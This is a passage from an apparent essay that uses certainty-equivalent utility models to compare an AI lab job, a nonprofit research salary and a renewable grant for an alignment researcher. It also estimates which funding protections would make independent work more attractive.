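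The lab salary is the bottom of Anthropic's pay range for alignment researchers. The nonprofit salary is what the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists for level L4 at Resolution. Researchers who can run a well-defined project on their own typically join at L3 or L4, according to Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. The 70% figure is a guess.

Halving or doubling over four years is not an extreme assumption for AI stock. Within a week of listing, Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price and lost more than a quarter of their opening value, according to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). An even chance of halving or doubling means an average gain of 25%, or about 6% a year. The price moves only once in the model, so the stock from all four years halves or doubles together.

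All amounts are before tax. The researcher spends income as it arrives and can sell stock as soon as it vests.

### Turning a risky income into a certain one

A certainty equivalent is the guaranteed income a person would accept in place of a risky one. To calculate it, economists need a rule for how much satisfaction, or utility, people get from spending c dollars a year. A common choice is

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

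When γ is 1, the utility formula would require dividing by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm of c instead. The certainty equivalent is the steady income whose utility equals the average utility of the risky income.

The number γ (gamma) measures dislike of risk, based on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If spending doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with a γ of 1 and a quarter as much to someone with a γ of 2. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person gets $50,000 or $100,000 a year. The average is $75,000, but a person with a γ of 1 would accept as little as $70,700 guaranteed instead, and a person with a γ of 2 would accept $66,700. A person with a γ of 10 would accept $54,000, which seems far too cautious for most people.

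Even so, economists most often use a γ of 10 in their models, as *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) points out. The published version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), combines 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish large estimates more readily than small ones, it puts the average γ at about 1 in economics research and between 2 and 7 in finance research, which mostly studies asset prices.

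Evidence on how much people work points to the lower values of γ. If extra money quickly lost its value, people would cut their hours sharply when their wages rose. Chetty (2006) used this idea in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* to estimate γ from labor supply studies. The average estimate was about 1, and the evidence was hard to reconcile with anything above 2. An earlier version, *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, drew on 33 such studies.

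The model therefore uses 1 and 2. Most of the evidence comes from people with ordinary incomes, so these values may not fit someone choosing between a grant and $700,000 a year.

### The three offers

**The lab job.** If the stock halves, it is worth $175,000 a year and total pay is $525,000. If it doubles, it is worth $700,000 and total pay is $1,050,000. The average is $787,500. With a γ of 1, the certainty equivalent is

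√(525,000 × 1,050,000) ≈ $742,000

With a γ of 2, it is

1 / (0.5/525,000 + 0.5/1,050,000) = $700,000

**The nonprofit job.** The salary is fixed, so the certainty equivalent is $346,000 for any γ.

**The grant.** The researcher needs three renewals in four years and has a 30% chance of refusal each time, so they can expect 0.9 refusals. Each costs them one of the eight half-years. On average they spend 11.25% of the time living on $24,000 a year and 88.75% living on $120,000. With a γ of 1, the certainty equivalent is

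120,000^0.8875 × 24,000^0.1125 ≈ $100,000

With a γ of 2, it is

1 / (0.8875/120,000 + 0.1125/24,000) ≈ $83,000

| Offer | Average yearly amount | Certainty equivalent, γ = 1 | Certainty equivalent, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab job | $787,500 | $742,000 | $700,000 |
| Nonprofit job | $346,000 | $346,000 | $346,000 |
| One-year grant | $109,200 | $100,000 | $83,000 |

The grant result depends heavily on how much the researcher can spend during a gap. If they had only $1,000 a month to live on, the certainty equivalent at a γ of 2 would fall to about $60,000. If they had nothing, the grant would be infinitely bad under the formula, so the model must assume some spending during the gap.

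The nonprofit job also carries some risk, since Resolution started with a single funder. Suppose there is a 10% chance before each of the last three years that funding fails and the researcher has to live on $5,000 a month from savings for six months. The job would then be worth $324,000 or $294,000, still far more than the grant.

### Why risk does little to make the lab job less attractive

A cautious researcher discounts the lab's stock only a little. With a γ of 2, stock worth $437,500 a year on average adds $350,000 to the certainty equivalent. Company executives also value stock-based pay at less than it costs their employer, because they can't easily spread their risk. NBER's *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives*, a summary of research by Brian Hall and Kevin Murphy, describes a method for measuring the difference.

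Stock in a young start-up is much riskier. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, studied founders backed by venture capital. The founders received an average of $5.8 million when their companies went public or were sold, but almost three-quarters received nothing. For a founder with a γ of 2, starting a company was worth only slightly more than a safe salaried job.

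Suppose the lab's stock had a 75% chance of being worthless and a 25% chance of being worth $1.4 million a year. The stock would be worth $350,000 a year on average, but with a γ of 2 the lab job would be worth only $437,500, or $91,500 more than the nonprofit job. A nonprofit may therefore find it much easier to compete with a new AI company than with an established lab that offers a high salary and stock that is unlikely to become worthless.

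### How much a researcher must value independent work

A researcher should leave the lab if the largest yearly pay cut they would accept, v, is greater than the difference between the certainty equivalents:

v > CE(lab) − CE(other offer)

They need a v above $642,000 to take the grant if γ is 1, and above $617,000 if γ is 2. For the nonprofit job, the thresholds are $396,000 and $354,000. Joining Resolution at L3, on $236,000, would require a v $110,000 higher than joining at L4.

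A greater dislike of risk barely changes the threshold for the grant, because it makes both the stock and the grant less attractive. Even with a γ of 3, which Elminejad and colleagues consider reasonable in finance, the threshold is about $602,000. The amount of stock matters more. If stock brought the lab's total pay to $1 million a year on joining, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, the threshold would rise to $955,000 or $875,000.

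Someone offered both the grant and the nonprofit job would take the grant only if they valued the freedom to choose their own projects at about $250,000 a year or more. Most people living on grants probably had no such nonprofit offer.

A job on the lab's safety team pays the same as the capabilities job, but a researcher who cares about safety values it more. Suppose a researcher with a γ of 1 values lab safety work at an extra $100,000 a year and nonprofit work at an extra $450,000. The capabilities job is then worth $742,000 to them, the nonprofit job $796,000 and the lab safety job $842,000. They join the lab's safety team, but would have chosen the nonprofit if the lab had offered only capabilities work. Lab safety teams can therefore draw people away from nonprofits as well as from capabilities research.

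### Changing one thing at a time

Five changes could make it easier to leave the lab:

- **A three-year grant.** The researcher needs only one renewal in four years, so they can expect 0.3 refusals instead of 0.9.
- **A year of savings.** The researcher has $60,000 and spends $5,000 a month during a gap. This covers two refusals. There is a 2.7% chance of three.
- **A guaranteed job.** After a refusal, the researcher can return at once to a job that pays at least as much as the grant. The model counts only $120,000 a year, because any higher pay would be for different work.
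- **A higher nonprofit salary.** The nonprofit pays $451,000, Resolution's L5 salary, instead of $346,000.
- **Stock already vested.** The researcher has sold $4 million of stock and spends 5% of it, or $200,000, each year in any job.

The last change is small by the standards of some labs. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of stock when the company listed (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though a typical employee probably has much less.

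The table shows what share of income, including any spending from stock, a researcher must be willing to give up to leave the lab. The first percentage in each pair is for a γ of 1 and the second for a γ of 2.

| Change, from largest effect to smallest | Offer it improves | Share before | Share after | Expected cost to a funder over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million of vested stock | Grant | 87%, 88% | 68%, 67% | None |
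| Salary of $451,000 | Nonprofit job | 53%, 51% | 39%, 36% | $420,000 |
| Guaranteed job | Grant | 87%, 88% | 84%, 83% | Up to $54,000 |
| Three-year grant | Grant | 87%, 88% | 85%, 85% | $36,000 |
| Year of savings | Grant | 87%, 88% | 85%, 85% | $26,000 |

The three-year grant and savings help almost equally, with the grant slightly ahead for someone with a γ of 1 and savings slightly ahead for someone with a γ of 2.

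Vested stock does the most to reduce the researcher's proportional loss, but the dollar loss is still about $648,000 or $618,000 a year, much as before. That loss is easier to bear because the researcher now lives on about $300,000 a year instead of $100,000 or less. A funder can't provide this wealth, but it can recruit lab staff when they are about to become free to sell their stock. The calculation leaves out unvested stock, which would increase the loss from leaving.

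### What each change costs

The cost of savings assumes that a funder provides them as a reserve that pays $5,000 a month after a refusal, up to $60,000. Most researchers would use only part of it. The longer grant costs $36,000 more because funders pay for an extra 0.6 half-years on average, at $60,000 each. That figure doesn't include the loss of two chances to stop funding weak work. A job guarantee costs a funder nothing if the researcher's old employer wants them back, but up to $54,000 if the funder has to pay the salary itself.

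Protection against gaps is good value because the money arrives when the researcher most needs it. Each dollar a funder spends on the reserve is worth $1.60 to $3.70 of guaranteed income to the researcher, depending on γ. A dollar spent on the three-year grant is worth $1.40 to $2.40. A dollar of extra salary is worth one dollar, and the nonprofit may have to give its other staff a raise too.

But none of the three kinds of protection would persuade many people to give up a lab offer. They matter much more to someone whose alternative is an ordinary software job at $130,000. To take the one-year grant, that person must value independent work at $30,000 a year with a γ of 1, or $47,000 with a γ of 2. A guaranteed job lowers both figures to $10,000. This fits the French and Canadian evidence, in which protection against failure helped people with modest incomes start businesses. A fund with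 little money would therefore do better to protect career-changers from gaps than to compete for people with lab offers.

### What the model leaves out

The model puts everything except money into v. Several of the things it hides there could change a researcher's choice:

- **Reputation.** A few years at a well-known lab may lead to better offers later, while a good independent paper can make a newcomer's name. The model ignores all income after the fourth year.
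- **Learning.** The skills a lab teaches could make it worth taking the lab job first, even for someone who wants to work independently later.
- **Colleagues.** People who work alone on a grant may miss daily advice from others in their field. A researcher who needs this could value the grant less than the nonprofit job even at equal pay.
- **Computing power.** A $120,000 grant may not pay for a project that requires large models.
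- **Beliefs about risk.** A researcher who thinks the lab's work could kill everyone may refuse the job at any salary. One who thinks the lab is the best place to prevent this may refuse to leave.

Beliefs about AI also affect how much the stock is worth to a researcher. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful may think the stock is much more likely than not to double, which makes the lab job more attractive. But the same person may worry most about a future with such powerful AI and doubt that money will be much use to them in it.

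Taxes would narrow the gap in dollars, since the lab job falls into higher tax brackets. Benefits would widen the gap between the nonprofit job and the grant, because Resolution provides health insurance and pays 4% of salary (about $13,800 a year at L4) into a retirement account, while a grant holder has to pay for both.
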